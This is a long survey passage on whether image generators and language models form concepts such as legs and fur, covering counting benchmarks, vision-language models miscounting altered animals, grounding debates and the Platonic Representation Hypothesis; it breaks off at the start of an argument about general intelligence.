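Large generators also have abilities that a plain prompt may not bring out. *Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that generators often struggled with unusual pairs such as "a hairy frog", but did better when a language model supplied a related, more common phrase to guide part of the denoising. In an example from *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026), the language model replaces "hairy frog" with "hairy animal". "Furniture with animal legs" might help with the chair in the same way. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* reports that carefully choosing the starting noise also brings out rare concepts. Both methods leave the generator's weights unchanged, so it must already be able to draw the rare object, although the language model or the reference pictures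 used to choose the noise help somewhat.

Newer generators need less of this help for simple requests. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports scores on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match short prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 (2025) scored 0.99 for single objects and 0.92 for pairs of objects, but only 0.61 for giving each of two objects its own colour, so matching attributes to the right objects was still harder for it than drawing the objects. Kamath, Chang and colleagues argue in *GenEval 2* (2025) that automatic judges fall behind as generators improve, so these scores may not match people's judgements.

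*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes their replacement test as 800 prompts, each combining three to ten objects, attributes and relations. A system in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) scored 84.3 out of 100 on it. That system can generate or edit a picture up to five times before submitting one, so the score measures what a generator can do with planning and correction rather than from a single prompt.

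*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested leading generators on 801 deliberately difficult prompts, including some that contradict common knowledge, such as a football team celebrating its own defeat. On those that contradict common knowledge, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement 27.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 23.0%. GPT-Image-2.5's success rate rose to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first.

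Some of the other gains from rewriting are weak evidence of hidden abilities. On prompts that required a calculation, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, probably because the language model worked out the answer and put it in the prompt. The improvement on prompts that contradict common knowledge is better evidence that the original wording had limited the generator. On prompts about perspective and three-dimensional layout, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% after rewriting.

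## Extra legs, miscounted legs and misassembled objects

A generator may draw a dog with five legs when the prompt didn't ask for five. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, may report four legs on a dog that plainly has five. A generator may also draw a bicycle with realistic parts that couldn't work together. These errors have different causes, although people cite all of them as evidence that AI doesn't understand legs or bicycles. The extra leg may come from a generator that represents legs but not how many a dog has. The wrong count may come from a model that relies more on its expectations about dogs than on the picture.

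### Drawing a chosen number of legs

Extra limbs were a familiar fault of early diffusion models, and newer generators still produce some. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) describes a collection of generated pictures that researchers chose for their conspicuous defects. In those from Midjourney, a commercial generator, the defects were most often in hands and limbs. Because of how the pictures were chosen, the collection can't be used to estimate how common such defects are.

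Further training can reduce these errors. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes training a generator to avoid pictures of people with artificially created anatomical faults. Anatomical errors then became much rarer, even on new prompts. However, the pictures were judged by another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, and such judges can overlook an extra limb.

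To test whether a generator can control the number of legs, a researcher can ask for an unusual one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, needed pictures of animals with anything from one to five legs, so they asked Google's Gemini to edit ordinary ones. Each request gave the exact number, included a hint about how to arrange the legs, and asked for legs that matched the originals. Two people who didn't know the requested number then counted the legs. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave the intended number and found the picture clear and realistic. They checked other kinds of edit in the same way:

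| Change requested | Pictures checked | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |

Gemini has some control over the number of legs it draws, but much less than over colour. If it had ignored the requested number and drawn the usual legs, almost none of the leg edits would have passed. The share with the right number may be higher than 36.4%, because the checkers also rejected pictures in which the legs were hard to tell apart. Adding a leg is also a bigger change than changing a colour, because the new leg has to join the body, have a place to stand and remain visible among the others.

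Even older generators could draw a five-legged dog, at least when a person chose the best results. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw 100 well-known animals from the side and then add a leg to each. They got clear pictures of 91 animals, 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. For *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues had Google's Nano Banana redraw unsuccessful pictures until they passed inspection. The resulting 554 altered pictures included a rabbit with four ears.

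Selected successes don't establish a success rate, but they bear on whether generators can recombine what they have learned. Photographs of five-legged dogs are very rare, and a generator that only matched patches would have no way to respond to the requested number. When generators fail, they often draw the usual version instead. Vo and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four rings when they asked for an Audi with five. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), which tests models on impossible or illogical scenes, includes a warning to its automatic judge that models "often default to normal objects". Wrong leg counts therefore seem to result from weak control over the number of legs and a strong pull towards the usual number, rather than from the lack of any concept of a leg.

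### Larger numbers, and drawing with code

Image generators match a requested count less accurately as the number rises. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Its score is roughly one minus the relative error, so a picture with 15 raccoons would score 0.75 if the prompt asked for 20. For prompts with one kind of object, FLUX.2 dev, a generator with downloadable weights, averaged 0.56 on requests for up to 25 objects and 0.08 on requests for more than 75. Half of the prompts also asked for things like blur or overlapping objects, which probably lowered the scores. The OpenAI results come from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, so they don't cover the company's current generators.

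Wadhwa and colleagues explain part of the shortfall with a simple model. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects, and the generator puts each of *n* objects into one of those places at random. Objects that land in the same place merge into one. The average number missing is then

n − M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^n)

In the model, if an image has room for 100 objects, merging removes an average of 0.1 objects from a request for 5, 1.8 from a request for 20, and 10.5 from a request for 50. Requesting ten times as many objects, 50 instead of 5, therefore increases the loss about a hundredfold. A regular layout should reduce merging, and generators did score higher when the prompt specified a grid (0.45) than a random arrangement (0.32). Two of a horse's legs could merge in the same way if they began to form close together. But merging can't explain a fifth leg, because it only lowers the count.

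The difficult prompts that Hu and colleagues wrote include some that require large quantities or precise measurements. Others require a picture to obey physical laws, for example by showing where jets of water from different heights hit the ground. The table gives the share of prompts for which each system met every requirement:

| System | Quantity and precision | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|
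| GPT Image 1 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompts | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8% | 25.6% |

The scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests, but they show rapid progress in getting quantities right. OpenAI's score rose almost fivefold between GPT Image 1 and GPT-Image-2.5.

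GPT-6 Astra used a different method and did best. It wrote a program to draw the picture, and a program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times. Its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for appearance against 5.5, but they suggest that some counting failures have more to do with rendering than with a missing concept of number. An AI system can represent "35" well enough to act on it, even though an image generator has trouble drawing 35 separate things.

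### What generators leave out or overdo

The pull towards familiar pictures can also change how often a generator draws something at all. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this without starting from a list of concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 features on the activations of DINOv2, which is not a generator. They then took 10,000 captioned pictures from the web and had four older generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw new pictures from the same captions.

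For each feature *k*, the researchers compared the generated pictures with the real ones:

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 means the feature is equally active in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. The two averages must differ by about 2.2 to cross either threshold.

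Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood-grain backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which the generators drew as nearly solid black. Some mismatches appeared in only one generator, as when Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew correctly. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show the largest mismatches, so some of these mismatches probably come from a shortage of examples.

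A low δ for bird feeders shows only that the generator seldom draws them in response to ordinary captions. It may still have a representation of them, since Park and colleagues' small models had abilities that ordinary prompts did not bring out. The exaggerated shadows are evidence of the opposite problem, since the generators had learned that animals cast shadows but drew them too strongly. The measure is also poorly suited to counting legs, because the average activation of a leg feature would hardly change if a few dogs among 10,000 pictures had an extra leg.

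### Reading five legs as four

Vo and colleagues made their pictures of animals with extra legs to test vision-language models. They showed each of the 91 pictures at three sizes to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In separate prompts, they asked "How many legs does this animal have?", told the model to count the legs, and asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

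All five models counted correctly in a sample of unaltered pictures. With the altered animals, they gave the right number of legs only 2.12% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got none right, although an older Gemini model had drawn the extra legs on request. This is a good reason not to treat errors in reading images as evidence about image generators.

Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, game boards and other familiar things, and about 76% of all answers matched the normal version. On yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, the models were right only 25% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the result.

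The models' activations also seem to contain information about the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the part of the network that processes the image, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. Some of that accuracy could come from the probe's own training, but the probe could not have done so well if the network had lost all information about the extra leg. Most likely, knowledge about animals overrides the visual evidence later, when the model produces its answer.

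Newer models do better but still have the same weakness. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models chose the number of legs, ears, wheels or other parts from four options:

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

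Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered pictures, getting 64.6% right. On average, the models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for only 11.4%. The rise from 2% to 50% isn't a measure of progress, because the second test includes many things that are easier than legs. Models got 82% of the altered houses and other dwellings right, but only 20% of the altered bugs.

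Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for what makes the models give the usual answer. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must be recognising the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and so did a warning that some counts might be unrealistic. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when they had added some. Models may therefore miscount the legs of a three-legged dog more often than those of a five-legged one.

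Worked examples can help more, though the evidence conflicts. Vo and colleagues found that showing models other altered animals, such as five-legged pumas, did not improve their counting, and some models gave responses that disputed whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues mixed normal and altered animals and balanced the number of legs across the examples. With 16 examples, the large model Qwen3-VL 32B improved by 32.6 points on altered animals but got 7 points worse on normal ones. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models, but the balance probably matters too. Mixed examples don't support a shortcut such as always adding one to the usual number, so the model has to use the picture.

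*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) includes a similar test with pictures of three-legged cats and one-clawed lobsters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.6%, the highest of more than 20 models, and most of the others did much worse. But when asked to count things that were not in the picture, it correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, the lowest score of any model. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 37.4% on the unusual animals and 96.4% on the absent objects. Gemini's good result on three-legged cats therefore doesn't mean that it generally relies on the picture. A question about apples seems to bias a model toward reporting some, much as a picture of a cat biases it toward answering four legs.

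Errors in reading images can also distort measurements of how well models draw, because researchers often use vision-language models as judges. Hu and colleagues compared such a judge with people on 117 hard questions about generated pictures. The judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly, and 91.5% of the time when the relevant evidence was marked first, for example with a box around each object to be counted. Studies that ask a judge whether a person's anatomy looks right, without this marking, may therefore miss some extra fingers and legs.

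*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of everyday questions, shows how inconsistent the leading models are. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four unrelated questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

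Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers from the 18 models in the study. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with questions about text and symbols, which fits the small gains that Alzahrani and colleagues found. The exam therefore shows that perception is still the weak point of the best image-reading models. It doesn't show that strong learned patterns always cause the errors, because most of the pictures don't contradict the patterns a model is likely to have learned. None of this tests image generation.

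### Bicycles that could not work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, argues in an April 2026 blog post, *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, that image generators don't understand how things function. One of his bicycle examples is a labelled diagram that ChatGPT had drawn for someone else. It looked good at first, but the label "seat stay", the name of a tube in the frame, pointed to the rear brake. The label "rear brake" pointed to the large gear at the back, and a label for a spoke pointed to empty space.

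Marcus then asked for a taller-than-average tandem with a rack and panniers, which he thought would be hard to find on the internet. ChatGPT drew the rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, inside the back wheel. The rear handlebar was shaped like a saddle, and the rear brake was part of the rack.

Many of the errors in the diagram are wrong labels, which a generator could produce even if it had drawn the bicycle perfectly. The tandem is better evidence that the parts were assembled wrongly. ChatGPT drew recognisable parts in places where they could not work, so it seems to have had concepts of the parts without a reliable model of how they work together. But Marcus shows only one picture for each request, so his examples don't show how often this happens.

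A common reply is that most people draw bicycles badly too, and Marcus concedes that the average person could not draw his tandem correctly. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested whether people knew where the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle go, and found frequent, serious mistakes. Some people thought the chain went around the front wheel as well as the back one, which would make steering impossible. Cycling experts made fewer mistakes, but still made some, and so did people who had a real bicycle in front of them.

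Given Lawson's results, the errors in the tandem don't show that the generator has no concept of a bicycle. People who put the chain in the wrong place can still recognise a bicycle, ride one and name most of its parts, so it would be strange to conclude that they have no concept of it. They lack knowledge of the mechanism, and a drawing can expose that gap in a person or a machine.

The reply doesn't fully excuse the errors, though. Marcus points out that hundreds of labelled bicycles are available online, and that anyone who knows bicycles well would notice the errors. A person who has never thought about derailleurs usually leaves them out or draws something vague, whereas ChatGPT drew one in detail and put it in the wheel. Training on pixels pushes a generator to learn what a derailleur looks like much more strongly than what it does, because a photograph of a bicycle shows its parts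 at rest.

A language model can supply knowledge that an image generator lacks. GPT-Image-2.5 did about three times as well on Hu and colleagues' prompts about physical consistency after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. Rewriting might also help with bicycles. If ChatGPT's generator drew a working tandem after a language model spelled out where the chain and brakes go, the original error would lie in planning the machine, not in drawing it.

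## What text-only models learn about legs and fur

A language model that can improve a generator's pictures by rewriting the prompts must have learned something about how things fit together. Leading language models now learn from pictures as well as text, so the clearest evidence of how much a network can learn about legs and fur without images comes from older models trained on text alone.

Unsupervised learning is different for a text-only model because people have already grouped legs into a category and named it. The model's training data contains the word "leg" many thousands of times, including in statements such as "a horse has four legs", but no images of legs. The model only has to learn how the word relates to other words, not discover that legs form a category.

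### How prediction groups words

At each point in a text, a language model condenses the preceding words into a list of activations, *h*. The model also has a list of weights, w_t, for every token *t* in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists to calculate how probable each token is:

P(t) = exp(h · w_t) / Σᵤ exp(h · w_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text is "the vet examined the horse's front" and the next word is "hoof". One training step then changes the weights for "hoof" to

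w_hoof + η (1 − P(hoof)) h

where η is a small step size. The step moves the weights for "hoof" towards the activations for that context. A sentence about a dog's front paw produces similar activations, and moves the weights for "paw" in a similar direction. After many such sentences, the two words have similar weights, although the model may never have read that hooves and paws are alike.

A table of neighbouring words shows why this works. Suppose someone takes 1,000 uses of each word and counts how often certain other words appear nearby. These counts are invented:

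| | "lifted" | "injured" | "brushed" | "thick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leg | 40 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| paw | 45 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| hoof | 35 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| fur | 0 | 5 | 50 | 45 |

Each row is a list of four numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions. It is 0.98 for "leg" and "paw", 0.99 for "leg" and "hoof", and 0.22 for "leg" and "fur". A diffusion model could similarly group different-looking limbs because they fit between a torso and the ground.

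An image model might mistake a fence post for a leg, but a text model is more likely to confuse words that appear in nearly the same sentences, such as "front" and "hind", which have opposite meanings.

### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models group items into the same categories as people do. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, such as "robin" in the category "bird". A clustering program sorted each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people had used. The researchers then scored the agreement between the model's groups and people's categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groups.

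Across more than 40 models, the average score was about 0.45 at the input layer, where each word has the same list of numbers in every context, and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, a fairly small model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, two much older programs that learn from which words appear near each other, came close to the best scores of modern models. Their results are good evidence that models can learn broad categories from shared contexts alone.

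The models did worse at judging how typical an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the models' representation of "bird" was closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. The test is rather crude, because people may write "penguin" and "bird" together when explaining that penguins are unusual birds.

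Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β × spread

Here I(X; C) is how many bits of information an item's group gives about the item's identity, the spread is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and β sets the balance between them. Eight words in two groups of four give 1 bit, and in four groups of two they give 2 bits. The models' groups had lower scores than people's categories, which the researchers interpret as the models gaining efficiency but losing nuance. But the clustering program chooses groups to make the spread small, and people's categories did not form that way, so the comparison favours the models.

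### Choosing the odd one out

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the properties that models use to compare objects. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, a text model, the names and short descriptions of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They gave Gemini Pro Vision, which accepts images, photographs instead. They collected about 4.7 million answers from each model, covering 1,854 objects, and compared them with a similar number from people.

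The third object determines which similarities are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

To explain the answers, the method gives each object a list of scores, *x*, none of them negative, and adjusts the scores to predict the choices. The probability that object *k* is the odd one out is

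exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, which a person might call "animal" and "fluffy". A cat scores (1.5, 1), a horse (1.5, 0) and a fluffy slipper (0, 1). The formula then gives the slipper a 0.72 probability of being the odd one out, the horse 0.21 and the cat 0.08. Researchers name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it and deciding what they have in common.

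Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 already known from people's answers. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human one. The shared dimensions included animals, food and vehicles. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals but none for colour or shape, whereas people had dimensions for red, white and tubular things. People also relied on more properties at once. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices almost as well as all 66 did, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5.

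The way the model was tested may partly explain the missing colours. The descriptions came from dictionaries and encyclopedias and mostly covered what kind of thing an object was, while people looked at a particular photograph of it. When the researchers used descriptions of the photographs instead, the text model's answers matched people's more often. The experiment also tested whole objects, so it shows that GPT-3.5 grouped animals together but not how it represented their legs.

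The dimensions describe a model's answers rather than its activations, and the two can differ. For the language model Llama 3.1, similarities based on answers correlated with similarities based on activations at only 0.55. An older study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that similarities also depended heavily on the type of question. Similarities inferred from a model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in those inferred from people's choices, but similarities based on its direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. A person's idea of a horse should not change much with the form of the question, so the tested model's concepts did not generalize well across types of question.

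### How fur feels and what legs do

People learn through their bodies much of what they know about fur and legs, such as that fur is soft and warm and that legs push against the ground. A text-only model has to rely on what people have written about them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how much models can learn this way, using about 4,442 words. They asked four models to rate each word as people had in two earlier surveys. Some questions concerned emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others asked how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions of the foot and leg, the hand and arm, and other parts of the body.

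The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of individual people. In 16 of 28 pairings of a model with a non-bodily question, they found no evidence that the model's ratings matched a person's less closely than people's ratings matched each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 pairings for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4.

The next table gives the results for the two questions closest to fur and legs. Each number is the gap between the similarity of two people and the similarity of the model to a person, divided by the typical variation. Zero means that the model matched a person as well as another person would:

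| Model | Trained on | Touch | Actions of the foot and leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | −0.43 | 0.18 |
| PaLM | Text | 3.98 | 2.28 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3.84 | 2.16 |

GPT-4 matched people's ratings of touch even though it had no sense of touch. Photographs may have helped, because things that look furry usually feel soft. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the questions most closely connected with vision, and this connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement across all the questions. The figure was only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM, and Gemini was barely better than PaLM on touch or legs. Images therefore don't guarantee better ratings, and GPT-4 may have done well for other reasons, since it differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of pictures.

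An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports the plain correlations for the GPT models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both exceeded 0.90 on whether a word stands for something good or bad. On actions of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 reached 0.58. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe such movements in writing, or that representing them depends more on having a body.

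These ratings measure knowledge of human experience, which is not quite the same as knowledge of legs. A model could correctly explain how a knee bends but misjudge how strongly people associate the word "hoof" with moving their own feet. All four models also date from 2023 or earlier.

A newer study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), suggests that the difference persists for abstract words. It took two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. People tend to connect even abstract nouns with bodily, emotional and social experience, and the study found a large and consistent difference between their lists and the models'. It also used sparse autoencoders to examine Google's Gemma models, and found features related to the senses and movement, internal states and social life. The models may therefore represent more about bodies than their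 answers reveal, though finding these features doesn't show that the models use them when they write about fur.

### The octopus under the sea

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, hold that no amount of text is enough to learn what words mean. The argument in Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU*, runs as follows:

1. The form of language is the part anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds.
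2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. A model trained only on text receives form and nothing else.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out that relation.
5. The model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training.

A thought experiment supports the fourth step. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

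The octopus does well at small talk. When the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can reply with the praise that usually follows such news. But it couldn't build the catapult, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because nothing like this has come up before and it cannot connect the words with bears or sticks.

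The bear example now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, because today's language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, even in combinations that nobody has written about. They also have far more text to learn from than the octopus, which had only the conversations of two people. But the argument doesn't depend on the amount of text. If meaning requires a connection to things outside language, a model could give perfect advice without having learned that connection.

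### Three ways of connecting words with things

One reply is that the words a model learns from are already connected to things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that a word's history in a community largely determines what it refers to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point at an elm and say "this is a beech", so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Similarly, someone who has never seen a hoof, and thinks it is a kind of horn, can still say something false about hooves.

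The text a model learns from has such a history, because the people who wrote "hoof" belonged to a community that uses the word for hooves. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's own use of the word to refer to hooves. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, which they leave open. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership too easy. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, a founder of externalism, required a speaker to intend to refer to the same kind of thing as other speakers do, and it is disputed whether language models can have such intentions.

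Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't directly answer Bender and Koller. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and meanings. Reference also requires so little knowledge that a person who has read one false sentence about a mathematician can refer to that mathematician. A model could therefore refer to legs while knowing almost nothing about them.

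A second reply challenges the claim that form contains too little information. Many relations in text correspond to relations in the world. People write that the hoof is below the knee, that the knee bends and that a lame horse puts less weight on one leg. A model that captures enough of these relations has something like a map of a horse, even if nobody has told it which objects the map describes. Research on colour provides some evidence for this. According to *The Grounding Gap*, earlier work showed that language models recover parts of the structure of perceived colour from text alone, such as which shades are similar.

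One structure can fit several things. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone discovered the difference, people on the two planets could have written the same books, so training on those books could not teach a model which liquid they were about. Image generators have the same problem, because rotated factors can fit the same images equally well.

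How serious this problem is for legs depends on how many ways of matching words to things remain when the relations among the words are numerous and specific. Researchers can test this by trying to match words with pictures without any example pairs, using only the relations among the words and among the pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such blind matching has worked on small collections with about 100 kinds of object but does not extend to realistic ones. So these relations alone can pick out some broad categories, but probably not anything as specific as a bent foreleg.

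The third reply accepts the objection for text-only models and proposes training on images too, which gives a model something outside language to connect with its words. Captioned pictures can connect "fur" and "leg" with how they look, but they provide much less information about softness, weight or the force a leg exerts, so a narrower version of the objection could still apply.

### Do text and image models converge?

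Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models trained on text and models trained on images might end up with similar representations, because text and images both reflect the same world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms, and predicted that the similarity would grow as models became more capable. If they are right, this would strengthen the reply from structure, since a text model's representation of animals would resemble one an image model learned from photographs.

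Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. An image model converted each picture into a list of activations, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item *i*, the researchers found the *k* nearest pictures, A(i), and the *k* nearest captions, B(i), and measured how many items the two sets shared:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here *n* is the number of items and *k* was 10. If the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a grey horse and the ten captions nearest to its caption share two items, that horse contributes 0.2. Stronger language models scored higher, as the hypothesis predicts.

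Larger models can score higher on some measures even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Measures that compare all the activations at once find more accidental similarity when the lists are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a lucky result. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and recalculated the best match, then set a threshold, *c*, that shuffled data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

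max{(S − c) / (1 − c), 0}

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. This correction largely removed the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, although the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues renamed the hypothesis after Aristotle, Plato's student, to emphasise relations between particular things.

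Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours depends on having few items. With 1,024 items, the score for one image model and one language model was 0.135. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008, while pairs of image models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, both models may choose the only other car, but in a large one the image model finds a car photographed from the same angle and the language model finds a caption about the same make. Similarly, the denoiser trained without labels grouped dogs by pose instead of breed.

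The score stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of all items. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a test with ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words, longer captions increased agreement between text and image models only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement reached 83% to 92% of the level between image models on a measure that mostly reflects broad divisions, but only 51% to 58% on one that ranks every pair of pictures by similarity.

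One of their results fits this account less well. Among pictures of a single class, such as one breed of dog, agreement on the ranking reached 77% to 85% of the level for image models. Good captions may therefore convey more detail within a category than the test with millions of items suggests. The prediction about stronger models also partly held. Recent language models did not follow the old trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning tests, but they partly followed it when ranked by how well they predict text.

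In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between neighbours and overall arrangement had confused which items a model treats as related with how far apart it puts them. To measure relations across a whole collection, they connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that the two networks shared. After the same correction for model size, this overall agreement also tended to rise with the models' ability. It weakened when they required the linked items to be at similar distances in both models. This restores part of the original hypothesis, but the network includes a link from every item to its nearest neighbour, so this test also gets harder as the collection grows.

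*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a correlation between models may be spurious and does not show that either one represents the world. It suggests judging representations by their role in a task. For legs, that would mean changing a text model's representation of a horse's leg and checking whether its description of how the horse stands or walks changes to match. The comparisons of pictures with captions also concern whole scenes, so two models could both represent horses as similar to ponies without either representing their legs separately.

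## Whether concept formation makes generative AI a route to general intelligence

Some researchers expect the kind of training that teaches generators about legs and fur to eventually lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed human learning and reasoning across virtually any domain. Those domains include mathematics, conversation and physical work such as clearing a table. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the term AGI is ambiguous and that an average undergraduate would qualify.

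The argument from concepts to general intelligence runs as follows:

1. Generators form concepts from data alone.
2. The same training can produce the concepts that general intelligence needs, including cause, number and purpose.
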